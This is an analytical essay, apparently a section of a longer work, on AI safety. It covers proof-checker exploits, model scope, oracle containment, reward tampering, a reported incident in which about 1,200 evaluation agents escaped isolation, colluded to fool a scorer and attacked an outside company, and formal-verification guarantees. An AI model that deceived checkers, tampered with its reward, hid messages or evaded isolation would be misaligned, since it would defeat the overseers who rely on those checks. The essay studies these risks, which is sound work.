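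His opponent agrees with much of this. He expects people to find more soundness bugs and some model to exploit one. But he thinks experts would soon uncover an exploit once they became suspicious, because they can examine a Lean proof in many ways. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz file back out as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error immediately. A program could repeat this test for every definition in a project. Metaprograms that alter Lean's behaviour also have to call a few distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Investigators can also study a suspicious proof without running any of its code, because comparator's exported data is safe to open.

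The Collatz case supports his view, since reviewers, including Anthropic's Claude, could tell that Kumar's file was a cheat. But it was easy to catch, because people had good reason to be suspicious of a file that supposedly settled a famous problem, and Kumar made no serious attempt to hide the trick. A small exploit in a very large proof would be harder to find. The opponent says he worries about this himself, because language models can easily produce 100 million lines of code.

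He also concedes that he has thought less about wrong statements, which seem the more likely way for him to lose. A proof of a subtly wrong statement contains no malformed definitions or suspicious functions, so most of his methods would miss the error, and someone would have to notice that the mathematics does not mean what it should.

Both men worry about training a model on an exploitable checker. If training rewards the model for deceiving Lean and any system that monitors its work, the model may also become good at deceiving people.

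### How these bugs differ from errors in a learned model

Lean's notes from July to mid-September 2026 describe eight soundness bugs, including the one in its memory management. Most of them have no effect unless someone constructs an unusual input, and the last of a million ordinary proof steps is no more likely to trigger them than the first. A learned world model has no comparable list of bugs, because almost all its predictions are slightly wrong. These errors can accumulate during ordinary use, as MuZero's did with every additional step.

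Lean's bugs are also easier to repair than KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups. Programmers can find the missing check and add it, and the fix applies to every future proof. KataGo's developers could only add training examples, with mixed results.

After fixing a bug in a proof checker, people can also recheck old proofs. The official kernel can recheck all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. If a robot causes damage by acting on a wrong prediction, however, running a better model afterwards cannot undo it.

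A single error does much more damage in Lean, however. A robot's model that is wrong about a tall box may still be right about cups and doors, but one proof of `False` makes every statement provable. A prover that found such a proof in training could use it to earn a reward on every problem. Training would quickly reinforce this, and the prover's score would rise towards 100% while its mathematics got no better.

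A bug that let a prover prove `False` would at least be easy to detect. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so with such a bug it could do both for the same statement, which is impossible in a sound system. Developers can also give a prover statements they know to be false and check whether it proves any. These tests would not reveal a mistranslated problem, because the proof of the mistranslated statement is valid and its negation can't be proved.

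## How the scope of a model limits what a search can aim at

A search's model scope is everything its transition model can represent, even wrongly, and it limits what the search can pursue. For example, a prover that exploits a bug in Lean is still only searching for a way to empty its list of goals. It cannot favor a bug that also switches off a security camera, because the list of goals is the same whether or not the camera is running.

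### The argument step by step

A tree search compares plans by the states they lead to in its model. If two futures differ only in whether an operator is at her desk, and the model represents both by the same state, they get the same score and the search does not favor either. The search also cannot try an action that the model lacks. So it can choose a plan for its effect on something only if the model represents that thing and some way of affecting it.

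The states in AlphaProof's search are lists of open goals, which don't represent computers, operators or reward signals. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, and no tactic can change that. By contrast, a world model learned from recordings of an office might represent the computers, the people who run them and the program that calculates the reward.

Suppose a counter gives a system one point for every theorem it proves, each proof takes 20 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. Proving theorems forever is then worth about 4.5 points. If the system could instead spend five steps altering the counter to give a point at every later step, that plan would be worth about 95. A search whose model covers the counter would rank tampering far above proving. If the model covers only goals and tactics, the search tree does not contain the tampering plan, however many simulations the system runs.

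This argument covers only the effects a search aims at, and a system can have others. Lean runs every tactic on a real computer, so a tactic could fill the disk or crash the machine. The search would favour such a tactic only if it also helped close the goals. A metaprogram that interfered with the kernel might do that. Training can also strengthen a habit whose wider effects no search predicted.

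A narrow model does not prevent accidents. A robot whose model leaves out a vase cannot plan to break it, but can still knock it over by accident because it cannot plan to avoid it. Narrow scope is reassuring for a theorem prover partly because a proof has little direct effect on the world, whereas a robot's arm can hit objects that are missing from its model.

### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a theorem prover in a thought experiment about how much people would have to restrict a very capable AI to make it safe. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the experiment as a dialogue, partly in outline. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and an *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions.

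Alice thinks an oracle would be much safer than an AI that acts in the world. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its designers can give it the goal of answering questions and nothing else. Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and runs the AI inside three layers of simulation without telling it about its hardware. Bob objects that the AI could manipulate the people who read its answers, and might deduce a lot about them from its own code.

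Alice reduces the AI's answer to a few bits, sent at a fixed time, and proposes asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob still objects that if the designers got the AI's goals wrong, it could choose the answer that makes a hostile successor more likely.

In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI outputs a proof in ZF. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work.

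The AI submits its proof to a verifier and nobody reads it, so the proof cannot persuade anyone. If the verifier is sound, it outputs 1 only if the theorem has a proof, whatever the AI's goals. Yudkowsky calls a system *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot foresee all the strategies open to it. Here the strategies seem few enough to list, because the AI either submits a valid proof or does not. A soundness bug in the verifier would add more, because the AI could then get an invalid proof accepted.

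The design limits what the AI outputs but not what it knows. An oracle that knew about people could still influence them by withholding proofs, and a comment on the Arbital page warns that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble. If people ask about many theorems and the oracle can prove 20 of them, it can produce about a million different patterns of answers by choosing which proofs to withhold. AlphaProof's model contains no people, so its search cannot withhold proofs in order to influence them. Restricting the output and restricting the model are therefore separate protections, and a system can have either without the other.

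### Is a safe prover useful enough?

Bob's final objection is that the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how the answer would save the world, since he wants an AI that could protect people from other, more dangerous AIs.

Alice says that the oracle could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob agrees that some fields would advance by decades but thinks MIRI's own research would gain perhaps a week or a month. Its researchers rarely have an exact theorem that they are unsure is true, because most of their work is finding the right theorem to state. If the AI also suggested theorems, it could slip a harmful idea into the design of future AI systems. Yudkowsky concludes that proposals for restricted AI often turn out less safe or less useful than they first appear,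 and that people should say exactly how they would use one.

One reply is that yes-or-no answers can carry a lot of information. A comment on the page compares the oracle to a *SAT solver*, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. People can recover the combination without seeing the solver's own copy. They first ask whether any solution starts with 1. If so, they ask whether any starts with 11, and if not, whether any starts with 01. A design described by 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 such questions.

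If the AI fails to prove that some solution starts with 1, it may be holding back, so people should also ask it to prove that no such solution exists. As long as they choose 1 wherever 1 is possible, the answers lead to one particular solution. The AI can refuse to cooperate, but it cannot choose which solution they reach.

*Interactive proofs* extend this to harder problems. The checker asks the untrusted system a series of random questions, and a false claim will almost certainly fail. This lets a checker with little computing power confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Finding perfect play in many generalised board games is one such problem.

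People could use such methods to get software that meets a precise specification from a system they do not trust. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, suggest that mathematical systems could help prove that other parts of an AI work correctly. This is a good answer to the charge that one bit is worthless, but it does not fully answer Bob, because the approach works only for questions that people can state formally, and nobody has a formal definition of a safer world. A request for a molecular machine would need a mathematical description of the relevant chemistry, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description.

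Today's provers are useful by more ordinary standards, since h1 alone settled eight open problems. But they output complete proofs for people to read and build on, rather than the single bit that made Alice's design so easy to contain.

### An agent that asks where its reward comes from

An agent with a wider model has to work out what its reward depends on, which AlphaProof's search never has to do. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would reach a conclusion that leads it to take control of its own reward.

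In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera reads, and all the agent's experience fits both explanations. The designers intended the first, but nothing in the agent's records favours it.

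The agent can test the two explanations by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent considers the explanations equally likely, the paper has a 50% chance of raising every later reward by 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected gain is about 20 points, and the agent gives up almost nothing to run the test. When it does, the reward is 1, which rules out the box's number as the reward. From then on, the agent tries to keep the camera seeing a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from accidents and from people, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that none would be left for humans to live on.

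A better box would not help because, as Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to. If people send a reward because they are satisfied, the agent can suppose that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can disprove this.

In a real system, a computer program usually calculates the agent's reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent that seeks reward may have an incentive to change this program or its output. The paper compares this with experiments from 1954 in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

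The argument needs several assumptions, and most of them fail if the transition model is given in advance and contains only proof states.

| Assumption | Proof search over given rules |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from | Fails. The search has no such hypotheses, because the designers fix the reward for each step |
| It tests them if the test is worth the cost | Fails. The rules are not in doubt, so there is nothing to test |
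| It has no strong prior belief in the explanation its designers intended | Fails. In the search, success can only mean that no goals remain |
| A test costs little | Does not arise. No tactic puts paper in front of a camera |
| An agent can gain enough power to secure its reward | May be true of the world, but no state in the search contains power |
| An advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest | May be true of the world, but no state in the search contains a contest |

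The willingness to accept a loss to gain information, which helped the planner with two models, also leads Cohen and Hutter's agent to experiment with the piece of paper. A prover's uncertainty about a theorem is logical, so experiments on its own reward would not reduce that uncertainty.

Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments could ban agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include humans. AlphaProof's search uses extensive computation, but its environment does not include humans, so the ban would not cover it.

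### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

Cohen and Hutter's agent chooses its actions to get reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. During training, a reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, but it does not automatically give the network the aim of getting more reward.

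Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens habits such as noticing rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot may work out that it could trigger the reward by pressing the button. But it has so far made its decisions based on rubbish, so it has no motive to press the button. It might even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

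Turner thinks that selecting an agent for high reward does not guarantee that it will aim at reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. Proofs that some learning algorithms reach the policy with the highest reward require the agent to explore thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on the essay that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour it. Lukas Finnveden added that the difference need not be large, since a system trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes defended part of Turner's view, arguing that a system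 might come to care about the task early in training and then deliberately avoid experiences that would change its aims.

Turner later added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning in a model. An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* shows with a simple example that even these methods can produce a system that tracks reward. A network learns to choose the left of two levers because that lever gives reward. If the reward moves to the right lever, a network without memory keeps choosing left until further training changes it. A network with memory, trained by the same method but with its past rewards as input, can switch after about five failures in a row without any change to its parameters. This network behaves as if it had a model of the levers and used it to get more reward, even though the training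 method does no planning.

AlphaZero is a less disputable case. Another answer on the same page describes its search as optimising reward, because it selects moves by their predicted results. So Turner's argument can't explain why AlphaZero is safe. The search aims for the highest score, but in AlphaZero's model, which doesn't include the program that records the result, the only way to score +1 is to win under the rules of the game.

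AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed, is at the other extreme because it considers every world that a computer could simulate. It also maximises reward explicitly. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and seize control of its reward, unless the reward were something like a constant, but he doubts that any real training process leads to such an agent. The disagreement matters most for trained systems with wide models, since a search over Go positions or proof states cannot tamper with its reward signal on purpose, however strongly it pursues reward.

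### Is learning the problem?

AlphaZero and AlphaProof have exact rules and narrow scope, while a robot's world model is learned and may have a wide scope. A learned model can also be narrow, so the difference in scope does not necessarily come from learning.

| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | AlphaZero, proof search in Lean | A perfect simulation of a laboratory and the computers in it |
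| Learned model | MuZero trained on Go | A model trained on recordings of people, machines and the internet |

MuZero's learned model of Go can be wrong about which stones remain after a capture. But its errors are limited to Go, because none of its training data shows a computer or an operator. Like AlphaZero's search over the exact rules, a search over this model cannot plan to influence anything outside the game, such as a referee.

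An exact model can also make it easier for a search to tamper with its reward. Suppose a program plays a video game by searching over an exact emulator of the whole console, and its reward is a number stored in the console's memory. Suppose also that a bug in the game lets a strange sequence of button presses overwrite that number with the largest possible value. The emulator reproduces the bug, so a long enough search could find the sequence and rate it above any legitimate way of playing. A learned model trained without examples of the bug would probably not reproduce it.

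Exact models of wide domains are rare because an agent is usually smaller than the domain it would have to model. An agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every course of action (MIRI, 2018), as when a computer simulates a smaller game console. A robot, however, is smaller than the world it acts in and is part of it, so a complete model would have to include the robot and the model itself. *Embedded Agency* contrasts such agents with the traditional picture of an agent that stands outside its environment and can model it in every detail. Systems that plan about the wider world therefore have to learn or approximate their models, which is why learned models and wide scope often go together.

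In practice, the scope of a learned model is harder to check than the scope of exact rules. Anyone can read the rules of Go and see that they don't cover the electricity supply. The scope of a neural network depends on what is in its training data, including things that nobody meant to show it. If MuZero learned Go from video of a room, its model might represent the player's face or the hand that stops the clock. Its designers would have to examine the network to find out, and MuZero's internal states are hard to interpret.

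### When a general language model does the proving

Most of the leading provers now use general language models, which model much more than the proof. In h1, Lean still determines exactly what each edit does to the open goals. But the language model that chooses the edits was trained on text about computers, companies, benchmarks and the people who run them. It probably also models Lean as a program that can have bugs.

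*General agents need world models* suggests that such breadth is hard to avoid in a general system. It proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely, which is not possible in most real settings. The result also does not show that a theorem prover needs a broad model, because an agent that only proves theorems needs to predict only Lean. Developers use general models because they prove theorems well, and those models also contain knowledge that proving theorems does not require.

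A system with a wide model will not necessarily plan about its operators, just as people who know how exams are marked mostly still answer the questions. But the scope of the model no longer rules such plans out, so only evidence about what these systems do can show whether they make them.

The most detailed evidence comes from a different kind of task, a test of computer-security skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine an incident at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Many then worked together to find ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company,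 although they recognised that this went beyond their task. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. AlphaProof's search can succeed only by proving or disproving a statement, so if it can do neither, it uses up its simulations and stops. The agents, however, knew that a scorer would judge their work, so they could look for a way to pass without solving the task.

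The agents' model of the scorer was also wrong. They had already found a way to produce answers the scorer would accept, but they believed it would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had apparently not implemented such a check, and the simpler cheat would have worked. A model can be wide enough to include the scorer and still be badly wrong about it, and here the mistake led the agents to spend much of their effort getting around the supposed check.

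This incident doesn't settle the dispute over reward. The agents tried to get a passing score without completing the task, which resembles the behaviour Turner thought training was unlikely to produce. But they were pursuing a score in an evaluation, and many had no honest way to pass. Turner also said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how starting from a trained language model would change his argument. Unlike his robot, such a model has been trained on text about scores and rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

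The incident is also imperfect evidence about provers. The agents' task was to break into software, so looking for weaknesses was part of the job. To read the records, Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, a prover built from a similar model also aims to pass an automatic check, and some of the statements it is asked to prove will have no proof.

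Developers can contain provers of this kind only by restricting what the system can do, as Alice did with her sealed chamber. They can cut off the network and check each proof with a tool such as comparator. These measures can work well, but each depends on software without exploitable faults, and the agents in the incident were also supposed to be isolated.

Sarma and Hay argue that flaws in a mathematical system are not inherently risky while people use it only for mathematics, but may become dangerous if the system is part of an AI with more general abilities. That AI could use such a flaw to give people wrong answers that are hard to check. In the full version of AlphaProof Nexus, AlphaProof's search is as narrow as before, but it works alongside language models, so its narrowness no longer limits what the whole system can aim at.

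### Does proof search plan over real outcomes?

One can reasonably argue that a proof search does not act in the sense that a robot does. Its states are mathematical statements, and the rules connecting them would be the same if no computer existed. Proving a theorem does not make it true, whereas a robot that drops a glass causes it to land on the floor. On this view, a prover explores what follows from some axioms. Calling its steps "actions" is a convenient way to reuse AlphaZero's methods, and arguments about agents that seek power or reward do not apply to the prover.

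The counterargument is that a proof search is a physical process on a real computer, and its success is a real event in which the kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepts one. Training rewards the network for causing that event, even if a kernel bug made it possible. *Embedded Agency* warns against treating any agent as cleanly separated from its environment, and a prover runs on the same computer as the kernel.

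The first description is right about what AlphaProof's search can aim at, because nothing outside the proof affects how it ranks its options. The second is right about what can happen when a prover runs and what training can reinforce, so developers have good reason to use sandboxes and independent checkers even for AlphaProof.

The two kinds of prover could respond differently to news about their own situation. Suppose the operators plan to shut the system down as soon as it proves the next theorem. AlphaProof's search cannot represent this information, since it is neither a goal nor a hypothesis, so the search would continue unchanged. A language-model agent could read the same message in a comment in its Lean file and might change what it does next.

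## Safety guarantees derived from exact and from learned models

When a system's model covers too much to rule out dangerous plans, developers can try to prove that the system will never carry one out. The proof needs a transition model because it is about the states the system's actions lead to. A proof about exact rules establishes what can happen under those rules, while a proof about an estimated model applies to the world only if the estimate is accurate enough.

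### Checking every reachable state

*Model checking* is an automatic way to prove that a system never enters a forbidden state. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible transition and records each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a forbidden state, it returns the steps that led there. If it finishes without reaching one, no sequence of actions can lead to a forbidden state.

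Unlike AlphaZero's search, a model checker covers every state a system can reach, which limits the size of the systems it can handle. A machine with 30 on-off switches has about a billion states, and each additional switch doubles the number. Engineers can often treat many similar states as one, which makes the method practical for circuits and communication protocols. Go has about 10^170 positions, which is far too many for a model checker.

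A *shield* uses the same kind of calculation while a system is running. It sits between an agent and its controls and blocks any action after which the system can no longer avoid a forbidden state.

A cart is on a track that ends at a wall. At each step, the cart can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. Its speed is now 4, and there are 12 free cells ahead.

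| Choice | Free cells after the move | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 5 | 7 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | Blocks |
| Stay at 4 | 8 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Allows |
| Slow to 3 | 9 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Allows |

Speeding up does no immediate harm. But even if the cart then brakes as hard as it can, it covers four cells, then three, and hits the wall on the next step.

A program can find every state from which a crash is unavoidable by working backwards. It first marks the states in which every action causes a crash. It then repeatedly marks the states in which every action causes a crash or leads to a marked state, until it finds no more. If chance or another agent affects the outcome, an action counts as safe only if none of its possible outcomes is a crash or a marked state.

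The resulting guarantee holds for any agent behind the shield, including a badly trained network that nobody understands. It covers only the states that people have declared forbidden, and it holds only if the cart behaves as the model predicts.

### When the rules are an estimate

Suppose the designers measured the cart's brakes on a dry floor. On a wet floor, the cart stays at each lower speed for two steps before it can slow down further. The shield lets the cart stay at speed 4, which leaves 8 free cells, but the cart needs 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 cells to stop. It hits the wall even though the shield's calculation contains no mistake.

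The designers could assume that the floor is always wet. The shield would then make the cart brake at once, while it has exactly the 12 cells it needs to stop. This protects the cart on both wet and dry floors, but takes some extra time on a dry one. It does not protect against an oil spill that stops the brakes from working at all.

The same problem arises with probabilities. If a system fails with probability $p$ at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table compares a system whose failure rate is known exactly with one for which data give only an upper limit on that rate.

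| Steps | Rate known to be 0.0001 | Rate known only to be below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | At most 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | At most 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | At most 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | No useful limit |

The two systems may be equally safe. If the second also fails at a rate of 0.0001 per step, its actual risk of failure over 1,000 steps is 9.5%, but its developers can guarantee only that the risk is at most 63%.

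More data can tighten the limit. After 3,000 steps without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001 per step, because a system with that rate would get through 3,000 steps only about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 steps without a failure, and guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of failure over 1,000 steps takes about 300,000. The data must come from the conditions in which the system will work, so even a million steps on a dry floor can't establish a limit for a wet one.

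### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide guarantees of this kind. In its design, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check the system or its outputs against the specification, and produces a proof, or an upper limit on the risk, that others can check. An output reaches the world only after the verifier approves it.

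For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules, including obeying traffic law and avoiding injury. The world model would cover the car's parts, other road users, the weather and the time of day. If the main assumptions failed, a simpler backup system with a shorter specification and weaker assumptions would take over.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in an AI system's safety. OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

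Even a very long test supports only a modest claim. In one of the paper's examples, a car that drives a million miles without needing help "probably" has a failure rate below one per million miles. A car with exactly that rate would pass the test 37% of the time, so 95% confidence would require about three million miles without a failure. The result could also no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

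One could instead try to understand the AI system itself and prove that it behaves well. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could be easier or harder than modeling the environment, depending on the domain. They give two examples with exact rules to show why it might be harder. The rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well, and the axioms of geometry are simpler than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. A readable model of the environment may also be easier to build than a readable network that acts in it.

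Each part can be more or less rigorous, and the paper ranks the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows some of these options.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The impressions of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
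| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A theorem in Lean already has the strongest kind of world model, since no fact about the world could make the theorem false. The same is true of some claims about software, such as the claim that a sorting program always returns a sorted list. A claim that a robot will not injure anyone, however, requires a description of robots and people.

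### Exact proofs from uncertain premises

The proposal combines the two kinds of transition model. A proof checker applies exact rules to each step of the safety proof, so people need to trust only a small program, though even that can have bugs, as Lean's kernel has. But the premises of the proof come from a model of the world. If the model gives a drug's toxic dose as 500 mg and the true figure is 50 mg, the checker will accept a valid proof that 100 mg is safe.

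Dalrymple and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose a plan provably satisfies the specification for $n$ steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The plan is then safe in the world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the plan has 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. The proof already shows no risk inside the model, so only a better model or a shorter plan can raise this figure.

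The value of $\epsilon$ is also hard to establish. Like the simulation lemma, the formula needs an error bound that holds in every state the plan could reach, and a model's average error on past data does not provide one. An AI system that can keep submitting plans until the verifier accepts one may end up exploiting the model's errors.

### Why critics doubt the world models

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols with fully stated rules, and that the physical world is not such a system. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proofs did not cover the descent through the atmosphere or the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. About half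 of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Removing all of the software risk would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

The threats that worry people most involve biology and human behaviour, which are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson thinks the only precise way to predict how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require accurate starting data. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

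Misinformation may be harder still. A chatbot's answer could end up in an email, a social media post or a political speech, so the designers of a world model could not know in advance whose minds it had to represent.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather have researchers study each threat directly. He develops a widely used software-testing tool and supports formal verification of ordinary programs, so his doubts are about the claims made for it in AI safety.

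The specification can also fail. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, and reports that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but programs routinely solve many practical cases, which weakens the result as evidence of a fundamental limit.

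### Conservative models and narrow domains

Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper, answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that a guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect. But the model doesn't have to be precise. A model is *sound* if everything it implies is true, even if it leaves out many details. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The shield that always assumes a wet floor works this way.

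Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly. The world model would contain a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe whichever one the person does.

Such a model is easy to make sound but hard to make useful. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop if it brakes hard, and a pedestrian running at 3 m/s covers six metres in that time. If the model allows any pedestrian to run into the road at any moment, the car has to slow down whenever someone is within six metres of its lane, which on a city street is nearly always. Ruling out sudden dashes would let the car keep its speed, but the model would no longer be sound, because some people do dash into the road.

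Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus enter. This would not require simulating a body, so it is a much smaller task than Dickson describes, although still beyond current methods. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection. Dickson mentions that a DNA sequence could do harm if someone inserted it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which does not require a virus to enter by itself.

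In a comment on Ammann's essay, Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, suggests that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and that DNA synthesisers refuse all others. Whether a sequence is on the list is an exact question, so a proof could settle it, provided nobody tampers with the hardware. The biology is still uncertain, but people deal with that uncertainty when they write the list. The 2024 paper's own example is more ambitious, because an AI system must verify that each sequence's risk stays below a limit.

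Ammann also narrows the claim to areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic effects do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thereby concedes much of the critics' case. One critic, who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper, complained in the comments that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend the method's feasibility, but about advanced AI in general when they argue for its importance. He also doubted that anyone could produce sound models that are useful for non-trivial cases, and asked for a demonstration.

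A powerful AI system might also hide a message to people in a correct solution. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The system can then only give that solution or refuse, which limits its influence to one bit per question. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice among them can carry. A commenter pointed out that the time or energy the system takes to answer could carry information too.

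### Monitoring the assumptions

A running system can compare what happens with what its world model predicted. If they differ, a simpler backup controller takes over. Ammann's example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation, where the designers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The approximation worked well enough for the robot to play against people, but nobody had proved a limit on its error. A monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as predicted.

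In one version, the *black-box simplex architecture*, the verifier only has to show that the system will stay in states from which the backup controller can recover for about the next two steps, rather than prove that the main controller is safe for the whole task. The shorter horizon helps because a limit can be quite good over ten steps even if it is useless over 10,000, as the earlier table shows.

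The warning may come too late, however. On the wet floor, the cart stays at speed 4 and has 8 cells left. It brakes to 3, as predicted, which leaves 5. At the next step the model predicts speed 2, but the cart is still moving at 3. The monitor detects the error with 2 cells left, but the cart needs 6 to stop. The backup controller has the same brakes, and the states from which it can recover were calculated with the same wrong model. The cart would have been safe if it had tested its brakes far from the wall.

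These guarantees depend on assumptions about the world, so it makes sense to monitor whether the assumptions still hold. The critic who asked for a demonstration considers monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real, which is true only of an unconditional guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can dispute them. This is an advantage, though it does not make the beliefs true. They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker's model only has to be right about one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every way things could go wrong, and people have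 to be able to read it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, launched the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan had three strands. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described the first as a shared platform for maintaining formal world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would adapt machine learning to the task, and the third would apply the results. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams across the UK were working on the third.

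ARIA has since stopped selecting a team for the second strand. In November 2025, it explained that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the team would have developed seemed likely to appear anyway (ARIA, 2025). The £18 million set aside for the team's work went to the first strand.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the updated thesis of May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, writes that an international agreement to release powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned call for projects to control physical systems, although the existing projects continue. It is instead putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

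The change moves the programme closer to exact rules. Software runs according to rules that people wrote, so a proof about a program needs fewer assumptions about the world than a proof about a power grid. There is also a good precedent in HACMS, an American defence programme in which formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a helicopter. Formal verification used to take too much skilled labour to spread widely, and ARIA hopes that AI provers will change that.

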